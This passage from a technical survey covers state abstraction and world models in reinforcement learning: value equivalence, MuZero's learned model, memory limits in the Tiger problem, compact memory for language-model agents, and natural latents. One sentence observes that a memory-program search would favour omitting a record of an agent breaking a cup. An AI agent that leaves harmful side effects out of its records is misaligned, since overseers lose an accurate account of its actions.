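This is because each function fixes one weighted sum of the ten probabilities in every state-action pair. Five functions give five equations for ten unknowns, which leaves five free in each of the 40 pairs, or 200 dimensions in total. Ten functions determine all ten probabilities. The true figure for five functions can be lower than 200, because the probabilities must also add up to 1. Unless the functions already imply this, it adds another equation and leaves at most 160 dimensions. With only two independent policies, the bound stays at 200 even for k = 10, because two policies aren't enough to separate the effects of all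 four actions.

A model for an agent with limited memory only has to be right for the functions the agent can represent. Suppose an agent in the 100-cell hallway from Abel's example stores one value for each of the 20 distances from the exit. Its model only has to be right for those 20 groups of cells, and the agent can't distinguish two models with the same transition probabilities between groups. A tighter memory limit therefore makes more models acceptable.

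Grimm and colleagues tested whether this helps when the model has little capacity. Using transitions collected by a random policy, they fitted some models by value equivalence and others by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which trains a model to predict every transition. They then planned with each model in two small grid games and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

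### Proper value equivalence

The choice of functions remained a problem, since too many of them force the model to describe everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, solved it by requiring only that the model give each policy in Π its true value function:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value according to the model. This removes the set 𝒱 from the definition. Unlike ordinary value equivalence, it can leave many acceptable models even when Π contains all policies.

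The robot's model with unbreakable vases is one of them. When only arrival earns a reward, every policy has the same value in this model as in reality, including policies that treat intact and broken vases differently. This remains true if the robot gets a one-time penalty c for breaking a vase, provided the model subtracts c when the robot goes fast past an intact one. The model can do this without representing a broken vase. Only a penalty at every step while the vase is broken makes the values differ. Going fast past an intact vase is then worth 1 − 9c in reality but 1 in the model.

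One of Grimm and colleagues' models of a four-room grid contained many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had its true value.

A maze with a single goal allows similar errors. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) observe that a cell d steps from the goal has an optimal value of γᵈ. The Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, deliberately uses this freedom by requiring only that a predicted state have the right value for the goal. In the maze, the freedom depends on different cells having equal values. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, the Q-values for one goal are enough to recover the true transitions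 if the goal gives no two states the same score. When transitions are random, their guarantee needs at least as many goals as states, in line with the ten functions in the example above.

A planner can use any model that is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, because the best policy in the model is then also best in reality. This condition is demanding, since even the world with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. Leaving out even one removes the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

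Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified version of MuZero's loss that omits the policy term, and assume that the errors in the value head are reasonably smooth. They prove that the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times the expected loss, but only for the policy that MuZero followed while collecting its data. A low loss therefore limits the model's error about MuZero's own behaviour, but does not limit its error about policies MuZero has never tried. When Grimm and colleagues also trained the model on the values of stored past policies, the median Atari score rose by a small but significant amount.

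The theory is closely related to the Q-value abstractions in Li, Walsh and Littman's ordering. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes properly value-equivalent models as Qπ-irrelevance abstractions, which merge states whose Q-values agree under every policy in Π. But the purpose of an abstraction is to determine which states the agent treats alike, whereas Grimm and colleagues ask which models are acceptable once the agent has a way of representing states.

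MuZero learns its encoder and its model together, so its loss affects which states the encoder can merge. If the encoder gives two screens the same hidden state, the model predicts the same rewards from both for any sequence of actions. If the real rewards differ, at least one prediction is wrong. In a deterministic world, two states are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions earns the same rewards from both. A MuZero that made no errors on any sequence would therefore merge only bisimilar states. But training tests the model only on sequences the program has played, five steps at a time, and uses the value head to estimate later rewards, so the states the network has to keep apart depend on its experience.

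### How accurate the trained model is

He and colleagues measured how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained agents from different random starting points in three deterministic environments: 30 in Cart Pole, 30 in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout, where it bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They defined the model's error, for a given state and sequence of actions, as the difference between the sum of discounted rewards in the real environment and the sum the model predicted.

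He and colleagues began with the policy that MuZero itself follows, which should be the easiest to predict. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 steps in Breakout, even though these were the lengths used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

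To test the model further from that policy, He and colleagues ranked all eight-action sequences in Cart Pole, and all four-action sequences in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

Many of these sequences are poor choices, so a model could be wrong about them without much harm. He and colleagues therefore also had each model evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, including better ones. This limits what planning can achieve, since a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model doesn't assign it a higher value. The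 effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

The last experiments tested planning directly. He and colleagues replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the search had to rely on the model's own predictions. They ran this search both with the policy head's guidance and with the same prior probability for every action. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the real environment in place of the model.

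| Environment | Agents | Search without the policy head | Search guided by the policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | Works to some extent, but far less well than with a perfect model | Beats the policy head alone, but gains much less than with a perfect model |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | Fails completely | Beats the policy head alone, but gains much less than with a perfect model |
| Breakout | 20 | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but doesn't beat the policy head alone |

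Besides saving time, the policy head evidently steers the search toward action sequences on which the model's errors are smaller, as He and colleagues found in Cart Pole. It does so because it has learned to imitate MuZero's usual behaviour, which the model predicts best.

When search used the value head, it still gave the same agents substantially better results than the policy head alone throughout training, though some of that gain may come from the value head. The model's main contribution, He and colleagues speculate, is to give the network a richer way of representing values and policies. Their evidence comes from three single-player tasks, and Go may be different. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points in Go, about the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional, when its thinking time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds.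 But that search used both heads, so the gain doesn't show how good the model would be without them.

### Lost boards and a missing ball

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied MuZero's hidden states by training it together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, MuZero's search tree contained impossible positions, reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or by playing on after the game had ended. The decoded boards were blurry in these cases, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In one example, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. The hidden states no longer produced a clear board, but they kept the result of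 the game, which was all the value predictions needed.

In Breakout the decoder often left out the ball, even though the agent averaged 359 points and could hardly have done so without responding to the ball. The hidden state may still encode the ball, just as it may encode a feature on which a probe scores poorly. The ball covers few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's loss. Successful decoding is also hard to interpret here, because the decoder's loss helped shape the hidden states during training. They may therefore contain more of the picture than they would if trained on MuZero's own loss alone.

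Guei and colleagues also found a reason why an inaccurate model can support good play. The search averages values over many hidden states, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated deeper in the tree.

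### Later value-aware models

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next hidden state, even when the real outcome is random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can still give the right expected value one step ahead. But if a model draws the next state at random, the loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one.

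Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, and a third state is worth 0.6. The loss is the squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of a state sampled from the real environment. If the model has the true probabilities, the two values differ by 1 half the time, so the average loss is 0.5. A model that always predicts the third state has a lower average loss, 0.26, even though it puts the expected value at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

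Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions. The true model's score falls to 0.25, while the wrong model's stays at 0.26. The correction clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on tasks with a simulated humanoid but made less difference with a simulated dog. Even with the correction, the loss ensures only that values are right on average, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately.

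They also report that the humanoid tasks needed an extra loss term, which trains the model to predict the encoding of the next observation. With a loss based on values alone, performance was no better than trivial. Several successors to MuZero use a similar term. It encourages the network to represent how the world changes even where this has no effect on reward, so these systems may keep more information than value equivalence requires.

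Recent work on TD-MPC2, a program for controlling simulated robots, also supports He and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar actions. TD-MPC2 belongs to a family that *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) classes as value-equivalent and MuZero-style. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that it persistently overestimates values, and traced the problem to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the learned policy. Discouraging the policy from choosing actions unlike those in the data improved results by large margins. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a version trained without planning underestimated values instead. When it evaluated a much stronger policy for making the simulated dog run, it predicted almost the same, far too low value for every episode. Training with planning made the errors much smaller, which suggests that search also helps by exposing the model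 to better actions.

A model that predicts observations accurately can fail at planning too. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) presents a model, written as program code, that matched its environment to within a billionth everywhere it was tested. The model lacked one rule that the test data never triggered, and planning with it obtained almost none of the available reward.

The reward alone would therefore not determine what a MuZero-style delivery robot's model contains. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving, value equivalence permits a model in which vases never break, but a loss term for predicting the next observation's encoding could lead the network to represent broken vases anyway. If breaking a vase reduces the reward by 0.2, a model that predicts values correctly for every policy has to include that penalty. But once the robot has learned to go slowly past intact vases,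 it will seldom go fast past one again, so its later training data will contain few examples of the penalty and its model may come to underestimate it. The robot would then avoid breaking vases only because its policy head steers the search away from going fast.

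## The Tiger problem: what limits on memory and information add

A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two closed doors. At each step the agent can listen or open a door. Listening gives a reward of −1 and produces a growl that seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After either door opens, the agent hears a random sound, the tiger moves behind a random door, and the game continues.

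This is the Tiger problem, a standard test case for planning when the agent can't see the state of the world. A person would describe the state as "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right", but the agent has only a history of growls, which gets longer at every step. Bisimulation and value equivalence identify what an agent can ignore without losing reward. An agent with too little memory also has to ignore information that would have helped it earn more reward.

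After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and it is better to listen again. After two growls from the same side, the probability is about 0.97, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. A growl from each side leaves the chances even. A simple policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other, which takes 2.7 steps of listening on average, and then open the door on the side with fewer growls. This earns about 1.08 per step in the long run.

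The policy needs five memory states: no lead, left ahead by one or two, and right ahead by one or two. The agent can forget the order of the growls and how many there were. An agent with only one memory state has to follow the same rule at every step. Its best option is to listen forever, which loses 1 per step.

### Histories that no small controller can tell apart

Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, starts from the agent's limits and works out which histories it could never tell apart. The agent is a finite-state controller. It has at most m memory states, a rule that chooses an action in each of them, and a rule that moves it to another memory state after each observation. The distance between two histories of equal length, h and h′, is

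d(h, h′) = max over controllers π of W(P_π(future | h), P_π(future | h′)),

where P_π(future | h) is the distribution of the remaining observations after h when the agent follows π, and W is the Wasserstein distance, as in the bisimulation metric. Nixon merges two histories if this distance is zero, which means that every controller in the class expects the same future observations after both.

The histories "left, right" and "right, left" record only the sounds, not the agent's actions. If the controller always listens, the two sounds cancel out in both histories. But if it opened a door first and then listened, the first sound was random and only the second is evidence of where the tiger is, so the two histories suggest the tiger is behind opposite doors. A controller with one memory state can't switch from opening to listening unless it has a clock that lets its action depend on the step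 number.

Nixon's counts reflect this difference. Over four steps there are 31 possible histories, including the empty one. If the controllers have one memory state and no clock, only the number of growls from each side matters, and the histories fall into 11 classes. With a clock, or with two memory states, there are 16 classes. With a clock, each of the 15 unfinished histories has its own class, and all the finished ones share another. The exact rule saves little here because it separates any two histories that some controller in the class could ever distinguish.

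Nixon proves that the merged model gives the right observation probabilities for every controller in the class. No model built from histories can do this with fewer groups of histories, and any other that uses as few differs only in the names of its states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem is a similar result about simple machines that read strings of symbols. It states that the unique smallest machine for a task comes from merging all beginnings of a string that no continuation can separate. In Nixon's version, the smallest model depends on the class of controllers as well as on the world. Adding controllers to the class can split groups of histories but never merge them.

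The guarantee about value is weaker. For controllers with a clock, merging preserves the expected value of any payoff that depends only on what the agent observes and does, such as a cost of 1 for each time it listens. The payoff for opening a door in Tiger depends on a hidden fact. For such rewards Nixon proves only that

error in value ≤ L · T · ε,

where T is the number of steps, ε is the largest distance between merged histories, and L limits how much expected reward can differ for a given difference in future observations. Nixon sets L at 110 for Tiger, the full range of the payoffs, and calls the resulting bound vacuous. With four steps and an ε of 0.25, it allows an error of 110, although the agent can earn at most 40.

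A small change to the game shows that even exact merging can fail. Suppose the tiger growls only once, always from its true side, and all later sounds are random. The agent may then open one door. "Growl on the left" and "growl on the right" lead to the same random sounds whatever the agent does, so Nixon's rule merges them. In the merged model each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, and opening either is worth −45. An agent that remembered the growl would earn 10. (No finite L covers this game.)

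Nixon also tested planning over up to ten steps with Tiger's usual rewards. Merging did not reduce the reward, but these controllers had one memory state and a clock, and their best policy was to listen at every step, so the tiger's position never affected their reward. For ten steps, planning took 1,549 seconds with the merged model and less than a second with the original.

### Paying for information by the bit

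An agent may also be limited in how much it can learn about its world. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) study this limit in *Deciding What to Model* using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given error tolerance. When engineers use the theory to compress images, the error might be the difference in brightness between the original and the copy. Here the agent compresses its description of the environment, and the error is a difference in value.

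The agent begins with a probability for each environment it might be in. Let M be the true environment and M̃ a simplified model of it. The smallest number of bits the agent needs is

R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D,

where I is the mutual information, or the number of bits that M̃ carries about M, and D is the average error the designer will tolerate. Arumugam and Van Roy define the error d in two ways. One is the largest squared difference in Bellman updates over a chosen set of policies and functions, so that a tolerance of zero requires value equivalence. The other is the largest squared difference in optimal Q-values.

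For example, suppose the tiger is on the left or the right, the wall is red or blue, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent opens one door and gets a reward of 1 if it avoids the tiger and 0 otherwise. Identifying the environment takes 2 bits. The wall's colour doesn't affect any Q-value, so 1 bit, for the tiger's position, is enough to get every Q-value right.

A higher tolerance reduces the number of bits further. A model that gives each door a probability of 0.5 needs no information, and its squared error is 0.25. If the designer tolerates an average squared error of 0.09, the agent needs about 0.53 bits, which is the information in a report that is right 90% of the time. One growl, at 85% accuracy, provides 0.39 bits and reduces the error to about 0.13. The agent should use no bits on the wall at any tolerance, though a person would notice its colour at once.

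When several facts affect value, a bounded learner prioritizes the ones with the largest effects. Arumugam and Van Roy imagine an agent that plays N games at once, where each action applies to every game and the n-th game gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. A standard learning method would try to learn the rules of every game. With a positive tolerance, the agent can ignore the later games because they add so little reward.

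Their own method recalculates the best compression before each episode, using the agent's current beliefs. The agent draws a possible environment from those beliefs, compresses it, follows the best policy for the compressed version, and updates its beliefs from the result. The expected total shortfall from the best policy, called *regret*, is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

after K episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, when d measures Bellman updates. Γ limits how much regret the agent can incur for each bit it learns. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified model, and it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The second is the cost of having simplified, which can recur in every episode. With ten steps per episode and a D of 0.0001, it allows a loss of 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10.

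The bound also applies when the agent's capacity is fixed. If the agent can acquire and keep only R bits, D is the smallest average error that R bits allow. A model with that error is the best this agent can have, but it may still be poor.

The proof assumes that a finite Γ exists for all episodes, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave for later work. The compression is practical to compute in small cases. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) suggests the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works when the simplified models come from a discrete set. How to apply the approach to large problems remains open. Psychologists have used similar mathematics to study how people plan with limited resources.

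### Choosing an abstraction by prediction or by value

Calculating R(D) assumes that the agent can work out how an error in its model affects value. Many learning systems use an easier test and prefer abstractions that predict well. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that this test can fail badly.

In one version of their setup, an agent chooses among candidate abstractions by scoring how well each predicts its own next label. A candidate can score well by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. In Tiger, an abstraction that counts the growls since the last door opened predicts its next label perfectly while the agent listens. An abstraction that records which side has had more growls does worse, because the side of the next growl is uncertain. The count gets the better score, although it merges "left ahead by two" with "right ahead by two",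 where the agent should open opposite doors.

Kandemir and Çelikok construct a case where this happens whatever policy the agent follows. The agent picks an abstraction that merges states with different best actions, and it can't detect the mistake from the labels it then collects. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so its average performance never approaches the best possible.

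Predicting raw observations avoids this problem because every candidate has to predict the same thing. But it causes another problem in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent seeks both reward and information. Such an agent may prefer a worse action because that action produces many different observations. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the agent's regret can also grow in proportion to the number of episodes K if the world has at least 2K + 2 states.

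Their alternative is to score abstractions by value, using an existing algorithm called GOLF. It keeps the candidate value functions that are nearly as good as the best predictor of the reward plus the value of the next state, and then acts on the most optimistic of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

H² √(X A T (ln |Φ| + XA)),

where X is the number of abstract states, A the number of actions, T the total number of steps and |Φ| the number of candidates. A hundred times as many steps gives only ten times the regret, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The number of states in the original world doesn't appear, and a million candidates contribute only about 14 to the sum in brackets.

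The guarantee requires that one of the candidate abstractions is correct and that rewards depend only on that abstraction's states. The negative result applies only to agents that choose an abstraction by self-prediction alone. Several of MuZero's successors predict their own next encoding, but they also train on reward and value.

### Memory for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually chooses each action by reading a text record of everything so far. The record grows with every step, so each decision takes more computation, and the record may eventually become too long for the model to read. Many memory systems shorten it by keeping passages that look relevant or by writing a summary. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) instead derives a rule from the decisions the agent has to make. Histories can share a memory slot, with a loss of at most ε, exactly when a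 single action is within ε of the best for each of them.

Histories have to be checked as a group, because three may be unable to share a slot even when every pair could. For example, one action might suit histories 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and a third 1 and 3, with no action that suits all three. Deciding whether a given number of slots can keep the loss below a given limit is NP-complete, so the paper's method, DeMem, splits a slot only when the data show with high confidence that two histories in it need different actions, rather than searching for a perfect division.

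On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 91.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 92.0% with GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The same models scored 68.1% and 76.3% when given the whole conversation. The best competing memory system, Mnemis, reached 88.8% and 90.6%, trailing DeMem by less than the variation between runs. The clearer support for the rule is that similarity between descriptions hardly predicted which pieces of evidence could share a slot (correlation 0.10). Retrieval based on descriptions found 66% of the evidence needed, compared with 83% for DeMem.

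In Tiger, the rule needs only three slots for the policy described earlier: listen, open left and open right. The policy listens again after a single growl from either side, so those two histories can share a slot. The controller needed five memory states because it has to update its memory one growl at a time. If it merges those two histories, then after another growl from the left it can't distinguish a two-growl lead for the left from a tie. DeMem avoids this difficulty because its limit applies to what the agent sees when it answers, and the system can consult the stored history when it assigns a slot.

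*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to update its memory step by step, as the controller does. After each step, a short computer program combines the previous memory, the last action and the new observation into a new memory, and discards the raw text. A language model proposes and revises these programs, and a genetic algorithm selects among them. A program qualifies if the agent's success rate on the training tasks stays within 10% of its rate with the full history and its memory is smaller than that of a simple starting program. This criterion is looser than any level of Li, Walsh and Littman's ordering, because the agent may act differently as long as it succeeds about as often.

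They tested GPT-5.6 Luna on household tasks (the first six rows) and science tasks (the last four), all described in text. Savings are reductions in the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, the model read per step.

| Task | Success with full history | Success with compact memory | Tokens saved | What the program mainly keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100% | 96% | 71% | Target, destination, object held, places searched |
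| Look in light | 95% | 100% | 17% | Object locations, what is open, device settings |
| Clean and place | 74% | 72% | 53% | Object held, cleanliness, places searched |
| Heat and place | 74% | 85% | 69% | Target, required condition, stage of the task |
| Cool and place | 76% | 74% | 70% | Target, required change, places searched |
| Two objects | 90% | 86% | 7% | Recent history |
| Lifespan | 100% | 92% | 48% | Living things and their stage of development |
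| Forces | 42% | 75% | None (5% more) | Recent history |
| Classification | 50% | 44% | 57% | Objects, their names and locations |
| Genetics | 67% | 83% | 38% | Plant stages, connections, failed actions |

Differences on single tasks are unreliable because each science task had only 12 to 16 test cases. On "forces", the agent with the full history scored from 42% to 92% in repeated runs. Across all 254 test cases and three runs, compact memory raised success by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 5.3. It also scored 10 points higher than a record of recent steps of about the same length, so success depends on what the program keeps as well as how much. For "two objects" and "forces", the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps, although a smaller memory may exist.

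The agent also uses most of what the programs keep. When Chittepu and colleagues hid groups of fields from it, success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 points. Such interventions are easy here because the memory is readable text.

The fields resemble distinctions a person would draw, such as whether an object is clean or which cupboards the agent has searched. That is weak evidence that limited memory leads to human concepts, because a language model trained on human writing wrote the programs and another copy of it had to read the result. The search selects programs only for success and length. If the agent broke a cup while looking for a plate, the search would favour a program that didn't record this, because the note would use tokens without helping the agent finish the task.

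## Agents with many goals: when different learners must keep the same distinctions

A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels can treat broken and intact vases alike. If its owner later asks it to arrive with the vase intact, it must tell them apart, and if asked to arrive while a screen is lit, it must track the screen too. Each new goal can only add to the distinctions an agent must keep, just as each new policy or function shrinks the class of value-equivalent models. Two learners may share few distinctions if each has only one goal, but may have to share most of them if both can achieve a great many goals.

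### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals, an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its policy. The outsider needs only the agent's choices when given different goals, not its activations.

A basic goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered sequence of basic goals, and its *depth* is the number of basic goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or find an engineer, so it has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it finds nobody.

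The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its *failure rate*.

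The delivery robot's world breaks the second assumption, because R is final and a broken vase stays broken. Suppose instead that the robot can walk back to L for another parcel, and that a caretaker replaces broken vases. An outsider wants to know how often going slowly reaches R (the true figure is ½), and offers the robot a choice:

- go slowly on the first trip, and then reach R *at most* k times in ten slow attempts; or
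- go fast on the first trip, and then reach R *more than* k times in ten slow attempts.

The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. When k is 4, the chance of at most four arrivals is 0.377, so an optimal robot goes fast. When k is 5, the chance of at most five arrivals is 0.623, so it goes slowly. The outsider raises k from 0 and notes the value at which the robot switches. Richens and colleagues use that value to estimate the probability as (k − ½)/N, where N is the number of attempts, which gives 0.45 here.

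An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits by how much. In terms of N, the error in the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

If p is ½, the failure rate is 10% and there are 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.053. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 90% if its guarantee extends to goals with 900 attempts. Rare events are harder to recover. If p is 0.01, the bound for 100 attempts and a 10% failure rate is also about 0.01, so the agent might know nothing about an accident that happens on one trip in a hundred.

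The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. To reach R at the next step, the robot should go fast, which always works, so it doesn't need to know how often going slowly would succeed. The longer goals reveal p because the agent must compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

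Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, however much data they had trained on, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

Recovering these probabilities doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method recovers the environment's true dynamics, which may differ from the agent's own picture of them. We also can't infer much about human concepts from the result, because the researcher chooses the list of states. If that list includes the screen, the goals include "arrive while the screen is lit", and an agent that is good at all of them must know how often the screen flickers,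 which a person would ignore. Learners that are competent at every possible goal agree because they must all keep everything, whereas human concepts leave most things out.

### Random, unobservant and uneven agents

Two of the assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing from its choices.

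Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to it. The agent only has to pick the likelier alternative at the start. Because the goals have no time limit, it can act at random after its first move until it has made enough attempts. The goals also refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

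Much simpler goals are enough to recover the model. The goal "arrive exactly five times in ten attempts" can be met by 252 different sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, each of which is a single sequence. If an action succeeds 20% of the time, an optimal agent prefers to try for seven failures in a row (probability 0.210) over one success (0.2), but prefers one success over eight failures in a row (0.168). Those two choices show that the action's probability of success is between 0.188 and 0.204.

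The assumption of a single failure rate for all goals is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 100% as goals get deeper. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best possible at some sub-goal does 90% worse when it must achieve that sub-goal 230 times in a row. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, so an agent can pass for some transitions and fail for others.

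The table compares the largest errors the three results allow, when the true probability is ½ and the failure rate is 10%.

| Result | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Cifuentes (random policies) | 0.355 | 0.079 | 0.022 |
| Lu and colleagues (one transition) | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

Lu and colleagues' bound is the tightest for short goals, but it never falls below about 0.031 at this failure rate. Their procedure also checks the agent against the true transition probability, so it can certify an agent's knowledge only where the tester already knows that probability.

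In all these results the agent faces one fixed environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that works in several environments and has to find out which one it is in. Suppose the robot serves two buildings whose rooms look identical, but the vases are glass in one and unbreakable steel in the other. A sign in the entrance hall, one step before L, identifies the building. Breaking a vase carries a penalty of 0.2. Going slowly past an intact vase is better by 0.109 in the glass building, and going fast is better by 0.05 in the steel one. To do well in both, the robot has to remember the sign. If it loses at most 0.01 in either building, the paper's theorem implies that the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings differ by at least 0.56, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

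If the penalty for breaking a vase is only 0.05, going fast is best in both buildings and the robot can forget the sign. Yamin and colleagues call such environments *control-equivalent*. This is policy-irrelevance applied to whole environments instead of states. It lasts only until a new goal, such as never breaking a vase, requires different actions in the two buildings and makes the sign matter again.

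### Information that matters far away

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, could explain why learners might agree without keeping everything. According to the hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. In a tank of gas, for example, the exact positions of the molecules at one end have almost no bearing on what happens at the other, but a short summary, such as the temperature, does matter there. If the information that matters at a distance is usually this compact, many kinds of learner should end up using the same summaries, and human concepts should be among them.

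Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner's summary must be available to another. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the link between the observations with hidden variables of their own, called *latents*. Alice wants a latent Λ that she could calculate from Bob's, whichever latents he uses. Two conditions matter:

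- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if Λ is natural. They also prove that she does not have it if Λ satisfies mediation but is not natural.

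Suppose that, after the delivery robot has finished, a camera takes two photographs an hour apart. Both show whether the vase is broken, so the vase's condition is redundant. The screen flickers at random, so its state in one photograph gives no information about its state in the other. The photographs have nothing uncertain in common except the vase's condition, so mediation holds too. The vase's condition is therefore a natural latent, and the screen's state isn't. A person would probably also pick out the vase's condition as worth remembering, even though the calculation doesn't involve any reward.

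If Bob's latents left some doubt about the vase, the two photographs would still match on it, so they would not be independent given his latents, which contradicts mediation. Conversely, Bob could use either whole photograph as his latent, so Alice can be sure of calculating Λ from his latent only if each photograph determines Λ.

Natural latents are rarely exact, but the result still holds approximately when the errors are small. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore also name the more common side, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

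Whether a variable counts as a natural latent depends on how one divides up the observations. In the Tiger problem, two growls are independent given the tiger's position, but a single growl leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about that position, so the redundancy condition fails. If each observation is a run of 20 growls, less than a thousandth of a bit remains, and the position is very nearly a natural latent. This dependence on the division could make the theory arbitrary. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that the physical world comes with a preferred division, since causes act locally and an animal's senses don't normally blend signals from distant places.

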